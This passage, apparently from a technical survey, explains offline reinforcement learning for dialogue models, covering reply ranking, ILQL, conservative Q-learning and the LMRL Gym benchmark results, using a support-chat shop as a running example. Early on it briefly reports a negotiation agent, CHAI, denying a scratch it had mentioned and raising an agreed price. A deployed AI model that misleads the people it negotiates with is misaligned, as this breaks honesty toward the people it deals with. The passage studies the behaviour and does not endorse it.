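| Best earlier system, with hand-designed dialogue moves | 80.4% | 0.66 |

Verma and colleagues conclude that the choice of safeguard matters much less than combining a language model with a value function. The results don't show how much of the gain comes from the value function, because none of the versions picked at random from the same 25 combinations. Sensible price limits alone might have prevented some of the language model's worst deals, such as when it replied to a request for $3,000 by offering to accept $2,200.

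Changing the reward had a larger effect than changing the safeguard. In a smaller test with 50 negotiations per version, a seller rewarded only for its price reached a deal in 34% of them, compared with 90% for a seller with a heavier penalty for rejection.

Sixteen people also negotiated twice with each of three sellers and rated them on four five-point scales. The ranking-only seller scored 15.84 out of 20, the language model alone scored 12.84 and an earlier system scored 11.25. People rated the ranking-only seller only slightly more fluent than the language model (4.31 against 4.06) but much more coherent (3.91 against 2.66). So unlike the penalized chatbots of 2019 and 2020, CHAI was rated higher than the model it was built on. It had several advantages over those chatbots, including a reward based on an actual sale price, a better language model and a value function that did not change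 the model's wording. The study does not show which mattered most.

Human-like replies can still be false. In one conversation, CHAI's replies to a buyer mentioned a small scratch on a wireless router, then denied it when the buyer used the scratch to bargain. In another, CHAI offered some batteries for $6, then raised the price to $7. Verma and colleagues note that nothing in the reward encourages truthfulness. If all five drafts from the shop's base generator contain a made-up refund policy, ranking them cannot remove the error.

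### Rewriting the logs

A ranking can also be used to improve the training data. Jang, Lee and Kim (2022) did this in *GPT-Critic* with MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which people help one another find and book things such as hotels. They first trained a small version of GPT-2 to imitate the conversations and a value function to predict their outcomes. At each of the assistant's turns, the language model wrote five replies, and the value function picked one to replace the reply in the log. The language model then learned to imitate the rewritten conversations. This cycle can repeat, and their released code supports three rounds after the initial training.

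This method tries to turn unsuccessful conversations into successful ones instead of filtering them out. It also guards against broken language, because the language model only imitates text written by a person or a language model. According to the summary of *GPT-Critic*, standard reinforcement learning methods easily fail to prevent this problem, even when they start from a powerful language model.

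The weakness of rewriting a reply is that the log still contains the customer's answer to the original. Suppose the shop's employee asked which lights were on and the customer answered "the red one". If the method replaces the question with advice to restart the router, the next line is still "the red one". Nobody knows how the customer would have answered the new message or whether the chat would have ended well. Jang and colleagues can compute a reward for each rewritten version because MultiWOZ comes with a program that checks whether a conversation meets the customer's stated goal, but the shop has only the outcome of the original conversation.

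### One token at a time, or one reply?

Ranking complete replies shortens the chain of estimates. In a chat with 200 tokens in ten messages, bootstrapping carries the outcome back through ten steps instead of 200. An error of 0.01 at each step could then add up to 0.1 instead of 2, by the worst-case bound from earlier. The maximum is also taken over fewer options. With independent errors that have the same spread, the highest of 25 estimates is on average about 2 standard deviations too high, compared with about 4 for the highest of 20,000.

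The disadvantage is that ranking is a poor way to search. Suppose a good reply requires a particular word at each of ten points, and the base generator chooses that word half the time. It will write the complete reply about once in 1,000 attempts, so five drafts will include it about 0.5% of the time. Steering that raises each word from 50% to 75% would produce it 5.6% of the time. (If the value function is wrong about those words, token-level steering is also that much better at finding a bad reply.)

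Snell and colleagues compared the two approaches on the human-written picture questions, using the reward that discouraged "yes" and "no" answers. Their token-level method did better than a version that valued and ranked whole replies, and it generated text about four times as fast. A well-tuned CHAI scored about as well as the token-level method but was less than half as fast and more sensitive to its settings.

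That sensitivity matters a great deal offline. Snell and colleagues could test many settings against a simulated partner and report the best, while the shop would have to choose one before any customer had tried it. But the comparison dates from 2022, used GPT-2 small, and covered one task with short questions, so it is weak evidence about long replies, where a token-level value function has more chances to drift.

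### What a tight restriction costs

A KL penalty limits improvement as well as damage. For rewards between 0 and 1, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality gives

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \mathbb{E}_{p}[R]\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p)}$$

If the shop holds the divergence over a whole chat to 0.02, the steered generator's success rate can differ from the base generator's by at most 10 percentage points. At a divergence of 2, the inequality no longer limits the difference. A 200-token chat reaches a divergence of about 2 if the generator raises a word's probability from 50% to 57% at every token. There may be no setting loose enough to allow real improvement and tight enough to give real protection. Even a small divergence does not guarantee good coverage, as the chi-squared analysis showed.

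Ranking has a more definite limit. A reply can be chosen only if the base generator writes it, so choosing among $N$ drafts makes any reply at most $N$ times as likely as before. With five drafts, the coverage ratio, measured against the base generator, grows by a factor of at most 5 per message, but over ten messages that limit compounds to $5^{10}$, or nearly 10 million.

The same limit makes rare good replies hard to get. If the base generator writes an excellent reply 1% of the time, five drafts include one about 5% of the time, and it takes 69 drafts for an even chance. As with Best-of-N, extra drafts raise the risk of picking an overrated one. If the drafts are equally good and the errors in their estimated values are independent, the winner's estimate is too high on average by 1.2 standard deviations of the error with five drafts and 2.4 with 69. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the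 shop would overrate the winning draft's chance of solving the problem by about 12 percentage points with five drafts and 24 with 69.

### Revising a plan instead of choosing a draft

More recent work lets the language model use the value function's estimates to revise its plan. In *Planning without Search*, Hong, Dragan and Levine (2025) trained a small network to evaluate the plan behind a reply, such as "appeal to the charity's credibility", rather than the reply's wording. The network estimates the probability that a plan will lead to a particular outcome. GPT-4 proposes a plan, and a language model suggests two good and two bad outcomes. GPT-4 then receives the estimated probability of each outcome and may revise the plan before writing the reply.

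In one conversation, GPT-4 planned to describe a charity's achievements to a sceptical donor. The network estimated a 58% chance that the donor would stay unconvinced and an 11% chance of arousing the donor's interest. GPT-4 changed its plan and offered financial reports and outside endorsements.

GPT-3.5 played both sides in all 2,500 training conversations for this task, and the simulated donors gave an average of $0.21 out of a possible $2. In 100 test conversations, again with GPT-3.5 as the donor, GPT-4 alone raised an average of $0.54 and GPT-4 with the value function raised $0.87. A method that simulated 30 possible continuations before each decision raised $0.78.

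Hong and colleagues also removed the revision step and had GPT-4 write five plans and pick one, which raised only $0.61. When GPT-4 could revise but saw a single estimate of success instead of the separate outcomes, it raised $0.53. The same pattern appeared in a shopping task and a hidden-role game, so most of the gain depended on detailed estimates that GPT-4 could use to revise its plans.

Ranking can only choose among GPT-4's first drafts, while revision lets it write a new plan but loses the guarantee that came with that limit. Nothing keeps a revised plan close to the plans in the data, which a weaker model wrote, so the value function may estimate its value wrongly. The method still worked when the simulated donor was the same model as in the training data. Real customers would be a harder test, and Hong and colleagues leave open how good and how varied the data must be.

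*Asymmetric Actor-Critic for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (April 2026) keeps the large model fixed and has a smaller one monitor it and step in during the conversation, on the reasoning that checking a reply often takes less ability than writing one. This improved reliability and task success on two benchmarks for conversational agents, and small open models supervised as well as or better than larger ones. The small model learns from examples generated for the purpose, so the results do not show whether the shop's chats would be enough to train one.

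## Can values be learned without asking about unseen tokens?

Keeping a generator close to human-like text limits how often it picks a token whose value is misestimated, but such tokens may already have distorted the value function during training. Implicit Q-learning changes the training so that it estimates how good the best tokens in the data are without ever looking up the value of an unseen token. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, introduced the method for simulated robots, and Snell and colleagues adapted it to language models a year later.

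### From the average token to the best one

The simplest way to keep unseen tokens out of a training target is to use the token that comes next in the log. If the staff typed "Restart", the target for the token before it is the value of "Restart", whatever the network outputs for "Invoice". Training with a squared-error loss then gives the average value of the tokens the staff typed, which is the value of the staff's own behaviour. Using these one-step values to steer generation improves on the staff's choice at each token, but each estimate is based on the staff writing the rest, whereas Q-learning bases its estimates on the best choice being made at every later token.

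Implicit Q-learning moves from the average towards the maximum by weighting errors unequally. It fits $V$ to the Q-values of logged tokens with the loss

$$L_2^\tau(u) = \big|\tau - \mathbb{1}(u<0)\big|\,u^2, \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

where $\mathbb{1}(u<0)$ is 1 if the token's value is below $V$ and 0 otherwise. Tokens better than $V$ get weight $\tau$, and tokens worse than $V$ get weight $1-\tau$. The $V$ that minimizes this loss is called the $\tau$-expectile of the Q-values. At $\tau = 0.5$ it is the ordinary average. At $\tau = 0.9$, squared errors for the better tokens count nine times as much as those for the worse ones, which pulls $V$ upwards.

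Suppose the staff typed four tokens equally often at some prefix, with Q-values of 0, 0, 0 and 1. The upward and downward pulls balance when $\tau(1-V) = 3(1-\tau)V$, so

$$V = \frac{\tau}{\tau + 3(1-\tau)}$$

This gives 0.25 at $\tau = 0.5$, 0.75 at $\tau = 0.9$ and about 0.97 at $\tau = 0.99$. A fifth token that never appears in the dataset could have an estimated value of 50 without changing these results.

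When all the Q-values are 0 or 1, the expectile multiplies the odds of a good token by $\tau/(1-\tau)$. In the example, $\tau = 0.9$ multiplies odds of 1 to 3 by 9, which gives 3 to 1, so $V$ is 0.75. When good tokens are rare, $\tau$ must therefore be very high for $V$ to reflect them. If only one token in a hundred is good, $V$ is about 0.08 at $\tau = 0.9$ and 0.5 at $\tau = 0.99$.

Kostrikov and colleagues prove that as $\tau$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches the best value achievable with actions the behaviour policy might take. They also warn that a higher $\tau$ makes training harder, so they tune it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes $\tau$ as the degree of optimism within the data.

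### Separating good choices from good luck

A second loss trains $Q$ towards the reward plus the value of the next prefix:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

The loss for $Q$ is an ordinary squared error, and it differs from the other loss on purpose. Suppose that after a certain question, half of the customers stay and get their problem solved and the other half leave, whatever the staff do. The question is worth 0.5. Taking the 0.9-expectile of the outcomes directly would give an estimate of 0.9, because the lucky chats would count nine times as much as the unlucky ones. Kostrikov and colleagues therefore let $Q$ average over what happens after an action, and apply the expectile only to the choice between actions.

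*Value Improved Actor Critic Algorithms* (2024) also warns that an expectile loss on the outcomes can make a learner risk-seeking. Its experiments apply the loss directly to $Q$ because their outcomes involve no chance. Text falls between these cases because only the customer's replies involve chance.

In robot experiments, the upper expectile helped most on the tasks least like text. Implicit Q-learning scored a total of 692.4 over nine datasets of simulated running and hopping, against 684.6 for a method with one-step values. Over six maze navigation datasets, it scored 378.0 against 125.3, and the one-step method scored zero on both datasets from the largest maze. The maze datasets contain few or no good routes from start to finish, so a learner has to join parts of different routes. It can do this because the routes cross, whereas two chats that have diverged never share a prefix again.

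The maze experiments used an expectile of $\tau = 0.9$, and the running experiments used 0.7. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that a high expectile cut the method's total return by 16.2%.

### Adding values to a language model

Snell and colleagues called their version implicit language Q-learning, or ILQL. They first fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 small on the dataset to serve as the base generator. They turned a second copy into the value function by adding three small networks, called heads, that take its internal summary of the text as input. One head outputs $V$ for the prefix, and the other two each output a Q-value for every token in the vocabulary. A language model processes all the prefixes of a text in one pass, so the value function can learn from a whole chat at once.

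The two Q heads start from different random weights, and training uses the lower of their estimates. If their errors were independent and normally distributed, the lower estimate would be too low by 0.56 standard deviations on average. Using the lower estimate counteracts overestimation most where the heads disagree. But both heads take the same summary of the text as input, so they may have the same errors.

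A third copy of the network supplies the Q-values used to fit $V$. Each update moves this copy 0.5% of the way towards the current value function, so halving a gap between them takes about 140 updates.

Kostrikov and colleagues trained a separate policy after learning the values. Snell and colleagues instead used the steering rule, so the strength of steering can change from one reply to the next without retraining. However, their method needs three language models during training and two to generate text, and training took about twice as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

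### Unseen tokens return when the generator writes

In the router chats, the staff always typed "Restart" at one point, where it was worth 0.6, but the network wrongly values "Invoice" at 0.9 there. Implicit Q-learning sets $V$ at that prefix to 0.6 and passes this value back to earlier tokens. The wrong value for "Invoice" stays in the Q head, where training neither uses nor corrects it.

Steering uses the estimated advantage of "invoice", because the rule needs an advantage for every token the base generator might write. That estimate is 0.3. If the token's base probability is 0.1%, steering raises it to about 11% at $\beta = 16$ and 94% at $\beta = 32$. Snell and colleagues tried both settings.

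To push down the values of unseen tokens, Snell and colleagues borrowed a term from conservative Q-learning, which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The term lowers the values of actions in general, and high values most of all, while raising the values of actions in the data. In its most common form, it adds the following to the loss for each logged action $a$, multiplied by a weight $\alpha$:

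$$\log \sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')} - Q(s,a) \;=\; -\log \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}}$$

The left side is a soft maximum of the Q-values, minus the Q-value of the logged action. The right side is ordinary cross-entropy, the loss used to train a language model to predict the next token, with Q-values in place of the model's usual scores. Robot actions are continuous, so the sum over actions has to be estimated from samples. A Q head for text already outputs every value in the sum, and the extra loss takes no more compute than standard language-model training.

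Each step of training on this term lowers every token's value in proportion to its share, $e^{Q(s,a')}/\sum e^{Q}$, and raises the logged token's value by a matching amount. If "Restart" and "Invoice" were the only two tokens, "Invoice" would have a share of 57%, and its value would keep falling because nobody typed it, so no logged example would raise it.

The same term also distorts the values of tokens that people did type. On its own, it would make each Q-value equal to the logarithm of the token's frequency plus a constant, so more common tokens would get higher values regardless of reward. In the first router example, the staff typed "Have" more often than "Which", although the true value of "Which" is 0.30 higher. Minimizing the squared error and the extra term together shrinks this gap to 0.22 at $\alpha = 0.25$ and 0.06 at $\alpha = 1$. When $\alpha$ is above about 1.4, "Have" gets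 the higher value. With rewards on a larger scale, the same $\alpha$ would have less effect.

In 2023, Sodhi and colleagues changed this part of the method to pull the values towards the base generator's whole distribution over next tokens, rather than towards the one token in the log. The estimated value of a sensible token then drops less when that token is missing from a particular chat.

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues prove that a large enough $\alpha$ keeps the new policy's average estimated value at or below its true value, at every state in the data. The estimated values of individual common actions may still be too high. Snell and colleagues set $\alpha$ by hand, to 1 for one task and 0.25 for another, so the guarantee does not automatically apply to their models. The guarantee also covers only prefixes in the dataset. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues note that a policy may still reach unfamiliar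 states when it runs, and one unusual token is enough to take a text generator to an unfamiliar prefix.

### Questions about pictures

The main test used Visual Dialogue, the dataset of human-written questions about pictures. Each turn cost 1 point until the answers had moved the right picture past half of the pictures that initially ranked above it. A second version of the reward took off 2 points whenever the answer was exactly "yes" or "no". A third also penalized answers such as "I can't tell". Values close to zero are better:

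| Method | Standard reward | "Yes" and "no" penalized | Other uninformative answers also penalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit language Q-learning | −5.21 | −5.57 | −6.57 |
| One-step values | −5.14 | −5.91 | −7.63 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | −5.07 | −7.48 | −9.13 |
| Fine-tuning | −5.25 | −10.85 | −15.16 |

Filtered fine-tuning imitates only the highest-scoring dialogues, here the top 10%, 20% or 30%, whichever worked best. Value learning shows no gain under the standard reward, since the margins of error are about 0.13 and the people were already good at the task.

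The other two rewards are a better test because they penalize a question only after someone answers it. The generator has to learn which questions lead the other speaker to say "yes" or "no". It learned this while remaining able to do the original task. The version trained with the "yes" and "no" penalty scored −5.41 on the standard reward, while the version trained on the standard reward scored −11.12 once "yes" and "no" were penalized.

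Most of this improvement does not depend on the upper expectile. Snell and colleagues obtained one-step values by setting $\tau$ to 0.5, and these values account for 4.94 of the 5.28 points between fine-tuning and ILQL in the second column. The penalty arrives as soon as the question is answered, so there is little need to plan further ahead.

The remaining 0.34 points are also uncertain, because Snell and colleagues reported the best of 12 settings for ILQL but the best of only 4 for one-step values. ILQL's best score came from $\tau = 0.7$. With $\tau = 0.9$, its best was −5.89, almost the same as the −5.91 for one-step values. The third column gives firmer support for the expectile, since ILQL beat one-step values there by about 0.9 points or more at every $\tau$ tested, whenever both used the same $\beta$.

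The expectile made a larger difference when the value function ranked complete questions rather than tokens. With 16 candidate questions, the upper expectile scored −5.89, compared with −7.35 for one-step values.

Another comparison bears directly on unseen tokens. Snell and colleagues trained a version that was identical except that its target took the maximum over the whole vocabulary, as in conservative Q-learning. Its best score was −7.32 and its worst −12.92, which is below plain imitation. So lowering the values of unseen tokens was not enough when they could also enter the target. (The change also replaced a moderate expectile with a full maximum, which would inflate values even among tokens that people typed, so unseen tokens may not explain the whole gap.)

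### How much depends on the settings

On the reward that penalized "yes" and "no", the worst ILQL setting scored −7.01, better than the best filtered fine-tuning score. The standard deviation across settings was 0.46 for ILQL, 0.35 for one-step values and 1.98 for the version with a full maximum.

The way a generator uses the values made more difference than the choice of $\tau$. Snell and colleagues took their best value function and compared three ways of turning it into a generator:

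| Way of using the values | Best score | Standard deviation across settings |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | −5.57 | 0.46 |
| Advantage-weighted imitation | −5.96 | 2.82 |
| GOLD | −7.58 | 0.61 |

Advantage-weighted imitation, which Kostrikov and colleagues had used for robots, trains a new language model on the logged tokens and multiplies each token's loss by $e^{\beta A}$, where $A$ is the token's advantage. It nearly matched steering at $\beta = 4$, but scored −11.75 at $\beta = 8$ and −12.11 at $\beta = 16$. Snell and colleagues attribute this instability to the weights. A token with an advantage of 0.5 gets a weight of about 7 at $\beta = 4$ and about 3,000 at $\beta = 16$, so a few tokens can dominate an update. Steering applies the same exponential only after training, so a bad choice of $\beta$ is easy to undo.

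The score of −5.57 came from choosing the token with the highest Q-value and ignoring the base generator. This is not strictly steering, but the limit of the steering rule as $\beta$ grows. It can produce readable English because the cross-entropy term has trained the Q head partly as a language model. In the Wordle experiments, where $\alpha$ was only 0.0001, the same approach always got the worst possible score. With the base generator included, the best result on the picture questions was −5.69, within the margin of error of −5.57.

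### Comments on Reddit

In the second test, the generator learned from Reddit comments and wrote a single reply to a post. Snell and colleagues used $\tau = 0.6$ throughout. With the toxicity reward, both ILQL and one-step values reached a perfect 0.0, compared with −0.74 for filtered fine-tuning and −3.51 for fine-tuning, so the expectile again did not raise the best score.

When 41 people rated samples of these comments, they agreed with the automatic filter. They judged comments toxic in 43 of 159 ratings for fine-tuning, 12 of 158 for filtered fine-tuning, and none for either value-based method at its strongest setting. Snell and colleagues suggest that filtering fails because the model learns nothing about what to avoid. A value function also learns from the toxic comments. When the filtered model wrote toxic comments, the value function gave many of their words negative advantages.

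Training on real votes gave the largest difference in the study, 9.83 for ILQL against 6.23 for one-step values. The scale runs from 0 to 10, and a classifier trained on other comments predicted whether each new comment would get a positive score. But the two figures come from very different strengths of steering, and the higher one came at a high price in variety:

| Method | Predicted vote score | Entropy of the replies (nats) |
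|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 4.87 | 127.65 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | 7.06 | 100.77 |
| One-step values, $\beta = 1$ | 6.23 | 33.75 |
| One-step values, $\beta = 8$ | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| ILQL, $\beta = 1$ | 6.29 | 39.11 |
| ILQL, $\beta = 4$ | 7.47 | 7.91 |
| ILQL, $\beta = 32$ | 9.83 | 0.18 |

Entropy measures how varied the replies are. A generator that chooses evenly among $n$ replies has an entropy of $\ln n$, so 0.18 nats corresponds to about 1.2 replies. At its highest score, ILQL wrote almost the same reply every time it answered a given post.

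At $\beta = 1$ the two value functions were equally good. With stronger steering, ILQL's score rose and the one-step score collapsed, which suggests that the ILQL values were more reliable far from the base generator. It's hard to say how much of this difference the expectile caused, since a $\tau$ of 0.6 multiplies the odds of a good token by only 1.5, and Snell and colleagues tried no other value above 0.5 on this task. ILQL's high score also came from a nearly fixed reply, so it could reflect some feature of that reply that the classifier happens to score highly. Human ratings could not settle the question, because Snell and colleagues found that raters were unreliable at judging which comments would win votes.

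On votes, filtered fine-tuning looks better than ILQL when variety matters, because ILQL beat its score of 7.06 only with almost no variety in its output. On toxicity, ILQL did better on both score and variety. At $\beta = 4$, it scored −0.47 with an entropy of 151, while filtered fine-tuning scored −0.74 with an entropy of 81. A shop that wants its generator to avoid a recognizable kind of bad reply is closer to the toxicity case.

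### Did the language stay good?

In their appendix, Snell and colleagues checked language quality by comparing generated text with what people had written in the same place. On the picture questions, ROUGE-L, which measures shared sequences of words, was 27 for fine-tuning, 24 or 25 for ILQL, and between 20 and 22 for filtered fine-tuning. These differences are small, and a good question can share few words with the one a person asked.

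In the printed dialogues, the best generators repeat themselves, a fault that these averages don't show. They ask "is there food on table?" twice in a row, or return to the colour of the same shirt and trousers. A repeated question uses up a turn, but the reward has no further penalty for it.

On Reddit, ROUGE-L fell from 7 for fine-tuning to 0.15 for the version that scored 9.83. BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings, fell only from 0.82 to 0.81. Because it barely changed when the replies lost nearly all their variety, it is weak evidence of their quality. People who compared sets of five comments from the toxicity-trained generator judged the set written at $\beta = 4$ more diverse than the set at $\beta = 32$ in 282 of 289 comparisons.

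### Later versions

ILQL is still in use. In *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning*, Verma, Tec and colleagues (2026) treat ILQL and outcome regression as the two standard ways to train values for conversations. They add conversations written by language models to a set of real ones and learn a weight for each conversation. A conversation gets more weight if training on it lowers the loss on real conversations held back for validation. They report consistent gains over several alternatives, with more weight going to synthetic conversations that resemble the real data. For the shop, this could fill some gaps in the logs. But the validation loss measures how well the values fit the held-back chats, which also lack the tokens the staff never typed.

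*VerifierQ* (2024) combines expectiles with a conservative term to score the steps of a model's reasoning. It applies a separate expectile to each half of the term to keep value estimates conservative without making them all low.

A more radical change came from Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024), in *Q-SFT*. They argue that ILQL wastes much of what a language model knows, because its value heads start from random weights. Their method has no value heads. It fine-tunes the language model's own token probabilities with a weighted cross-entropy loss, in which a token's weight is its estimated value. In theory, the learned probability $p$ of a token with a non-negligible value then satisfies

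$$Q^*(s,a) \;\ge\; p(a \mid s) \;\ge\; Q^*(s,a)\,\pi_\beta(a \mid s)$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour policy. The estimate is never too high, but it may be far too low for rare tokens. If the staff used a phrase 1% of the time and it always worked, its estimated value could be anywhere from 0.01 to 1. The target also takes a maximum over next tokens again, after dividing by the base generator's probabilities, so it gives up the rule of consulting only logged tokens.

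Hong, Dragan and Levine also reran ILQL on GPT-2 medium and on a model that handles images, using data from game programs and GPT-3.5 rather than people. ILQL beat imitation at a guessing game, scoring −14.2 against −17.3, but did worse on four of six kinds of household task. When they trained larger versions of GPT-2 on a tenth of the guessing-game data, Q-SFT did much better than ILQL. This is some evidence that a better language model would not improve on ILQL's results with GPT-2 small as much as one might hope.

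### Good choices or lucky customers?

The separate Q-function is supposed to average over customers before $V$ estimates the value of the best token, but a long prefix has only one recorded continuation. If the network memorizes its training chats, the Q-value of the last token in a message becomes the outcome of one chat. The expectile then gives extra weight to lucky chats, which is the error the separate Q-function was meant to prevent.

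Suppose half of all chats succeed regardless of what the staff type, and the chats share an opening, then split in two repeatedly until each has its own branch. If the network memorizes every outcome and $\tau$ is 0.9, the estimated value averages 0.70 at the last split and 0.85 at the one before it, although the true value is 0.50 everywhere. At $\tau = 0.7$, the averages are 0.60 and 0.68. The inflation comes entirely from tokens that people typed, so the cross-entropy term would not remove it.

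A network that pools similar chats well would avoid much of this, and taking the lower of two Q estimates may help where they disagree. Snell and colleagues tested a related case by relabelling moderately toxic comments at random as either harmless or highly toxic. ILQL still reached a perfect score, while filtered fine-tuning fell from −0.74 to −1.61, so the network had evidently learned to average over the random labels. But $\tau$ was only 0.6, and one-step values did equally well. Moderately toxic comments also have recognizable wording, whereas a customer's patience may leave no trace in the text until the chat is nearly over.

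Even perfect averaging would not help where the staff knew something that the logs omit. In the outage example, the two replies have success rates of 90% and 70% in the logs, so $V$ is 0.88 at $\tau = 0.9$. But a generator that cannot see the status page can solve at most 80% of cases. One-step values give 0.80 for the prefix but still rank the two replies in the wrong order.

Neither Kostrikov and colleagues nor Snell and colleagues measured how much luck inflates values in text, so the danger remains theoretical. ILQL scored lower on the picture questions at $\tau = 0.9$ than at $\tau = 0.7$. Luck could explain this, but a simpler explanation is that higher expectiles are harder to learn. A direct test would be to have a simulated customer answer the same message many times, then compare the average outcome with the value learned from a single answer.

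## Is it safer to learn from observed outcomes than from the model's own estimates?

Implicit Q-learning keeps unseen tokens out of its training targets, but the targets still contain the network's own estimates, so one conversation that went well by chance can raise the estimated values of many earlier prefixes. Outcome regression trains only on recorded results, so a wrong estimate at one prefix never becomes the target for another.

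The shop can also check values learned from observed outcomes. It can hold back 1,000 chats, find the prefixes where the network predicts a 70% chance of success, and see whether the staff solved about 70% of those chats. It can't check a value learned with a high expectile this way, because that value predicts how chats would end under a better writer than the staff, and the logs contain no chats by that writer.

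Outcome regression is safer to train, but its values only describe how well the human writers did from each prefix. It gives no protection once the values are used to steer generation, because steering still requires values for tokens that nobody wrote.

### One step of improvement or several

Snell and colleagues use film reviews to show where a single step of policy improvement fails. Their term refers to steering text generation by the expected outcome if the original writers had continued the text. Good reviews tend to begin "The movie was" and bad ones "The movie wasn't", but the very best also begin "The movie wasn't", so this method can steer away from the opening that leads to the best reviews.

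Suppose every review that continues with "was" scores 0.6. Of those that continue with "wasn't", nine in ten are complaints that score 0.1, and one in ten turns into lavish praise that scores 1. Outcome regression values "was" at 0.6 and "wasn't" at 0.19, so a generator that always takes the highest value writes "was" and scores 0.6. Bootstrapping with a maximum values "wasn't" at 1, the score of its best continuation, so the same generator writes "wasn't", continues with the praise and scores 1.

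A second round of outcome regression would also find the route. After the first round, the generator would follow "wasn't" with praise, so the reviews it completed from there would score 1. But observing those scores requires new text from the improved generator. A learner with only the old reviews has to estimate the score, as bootstrapping does at every step.

Snell and colleagues built a version of this problem from Wordle, a game in which the player has six guesses at a hidden five-letter word and sees after each guess which letters are right. Each wrong guess costs 1 point. Three programs played the games in the dataset:

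- A strong program, with 9% of the games, always chose the most informative word.
- A saboteur, with 45.5%, copied the strong program's first two guesses and then kept repeating them.
- A mediocre program, with 45.5%, guessed at random half the time and otherwise chose a word that fitted the known letters.

Only about one in six games with a strong opening continued well. If a strong game scores −3 and a sabotaged one −6, games with a strong opening average −5.5, so a mediocre program that averages −4.5 looks better to follow. ILQL more often gave the higher value to the strong program's moves, while one-step values were higher for the mediocre program's. The researchers designed the data to produce this contrast and acknowledge that real language tasks may not have the same structure.

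The researchers also used 214,930 games that people had posted on Twitter. The tweets show only the colours that each guess received, so the researchers filled in words from a list of 200 that would have produced those colours. The games therefore keep the number of guesses people took but not the words they guessed. ILQL scored −2.13, one-step values −2.23, filtered fine-tuning −2.38 and plain imitation −2.61, each give or take about 0.03. A strong scripted player scored −1.75. One-step values achieved about four-fifths of ILQL's gain over imitation.

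Neither Wordle test compares outcome regression with bootstrapping, because these one-step values also rely on the network's estimate for the next prefix.

### Ten tests of outcome regression against bootstrapping

*LMRL Gym* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2023) made that comparison on five text games and three conversation tasks. Two of the games, a maze and Text-Nav, come in fully and partially observed versions. The maze text includes the player's coordinates only in the fully observed version. In Text-Nav, the player must carry stale food to the fridge in a ten-room house, with or without information about location.

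All the trained models were versions of GPT-2, from the small one for the games to the 1.5-billion-parameter one for Car Dealer. Both value methods steered a model that imitated the data. The scores put the lowest possible return at 0, the dataset's average at 50 and the highest return at 100:

| Task | Outcome regression | ILQL | Imitation | Filtered imitation | Filtered imitation (online) | PPO (online) | GPT-4 with examples |
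|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, fully observed | 75.0 | 99.9 | 58.2 | 68.9 | 57.4 | 79.7 | 78.2 |
| Maze, partially observed | 52.4 | 76.3 | 53.1 | 50.1 | 53.1 | 42.4 | 60.4 |
| Text-Nav, fully observed | 71.9 | 91.8 | 53.7 | 65.1 | 74.5 | 87.1 | 67.5 |
| Text-Nav, partially observed | 71.6 | 83.7 | 49.7 | 60.5 | 68.4 | 85.5 | 40.2 |
| Wordle | 94.9 | 97.7 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 95.2 | 84.2 | 15.4 |
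| Chess | 46.5 | 47.3 | 47.2 | 42.9 | 47.2 | 48.0 | 0 |
| Chess endgames | 50.2 | 45.8 | 35.1 | 17.7 | 36.2 | 77.5 | 0 |
| Twenty Questions | 87.1 | 82.9 | 57.1 | 77.1 | 55.2 | 72.9 | 95.7 |
| Guess My City | 88.0 | 75.0 | 30.0 | 48.0 | 31.6 | 49.9 | 92.3 |
| Car Dealer | 57.2 | 46.3 | 44.5 | 54.8 | 40.4 | 50.5 | 53.5 |

ILQL did better than outcome regression in both mazes, in both versions of Text-Nav and in Wordle, but worse in all three conversations and in the chess endgames. The chess results are weak evidence, because about a quarter of each value method's moves were illegal.

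The scaled scores make some small differences look large. In Twenty Questions, the gap between 87.1 and 82.9 is 0.3 of a question per game. In Guess My City, the gap is 1.3 questions. ILQL's raw score there, −12.5, converts to about 81 under the benchmark's formula rather than 75.0, which makes the scaled gap smaller but doesn't eliminate it. In Wordle, ILQL used about a tenth of a guess fewer, but in the fully observed maze it used 41 fewer moves out of a possible 100.

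Abdulhai and colleagues designed the maze data to require stitching. A program that moved at random 85% of the time produced the routes, and each route stayed within one of three sections of the maze. No route ran from the far end to the goal, so an average of past outcomes is little help in learning how to get there. But routes within a section share squares, which lets bootstrapping join them.

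Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that bootstrapping is harder to scale to more complex text. That would explain the results for conversations but not for chess endgames, where the text is only a chess position. The rarity of repeated states could explain both. About 93% of the positions in the endgame data were unique, and conversations also rarely return to an earlier state, so bootstrapping has few chances to combine parts of different trajectories and adds errors with little benefit.

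The results have no margins of error. In the conversations, outcome regression steered with $\beta = 16$ while ILQL used $\beta = 4$, so part of outcome regression's lead may come from stronger steering. Both methods also used the term that pushes down the values of unseen tokens, so here too the results don't show how outcome regression performs without it.

Language models wrote all of the conversations. GPT-3.5 generated an initial set for each task. Smaller models trained on that set then generated 100,000 games of Twenty Questions, 100,000 of Guess My City and 19,000 car sales by conversing with each other. Language models also played the other speaker in the tests. Each simulated car buyer had one of three personalities, such as one that liked discounts, and a seller could infer which within a few lines. Real customers vary more, so a sale's outcome would be harder to attribute to the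 seller's words.

The online methods could collect new games, but this did not always help. PPO, a standard algorithm that trains the generator directly on its own attempts, did best in the endgames, winning 88% of games compared with 69% for outcome regression and 57% for ILQL. Better data alone does not explain this advantage, because a model that imitated the games PPO had collected reached a raw score of at most 0.235, compared with PPO's 0.814. Yet PPO did worse than outcome regression in all three conversations. Abdulhai and colleagues report that its training was unstable, and they limited it to fewer than 100,000 samples.

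### Predicting whether a text will succeed

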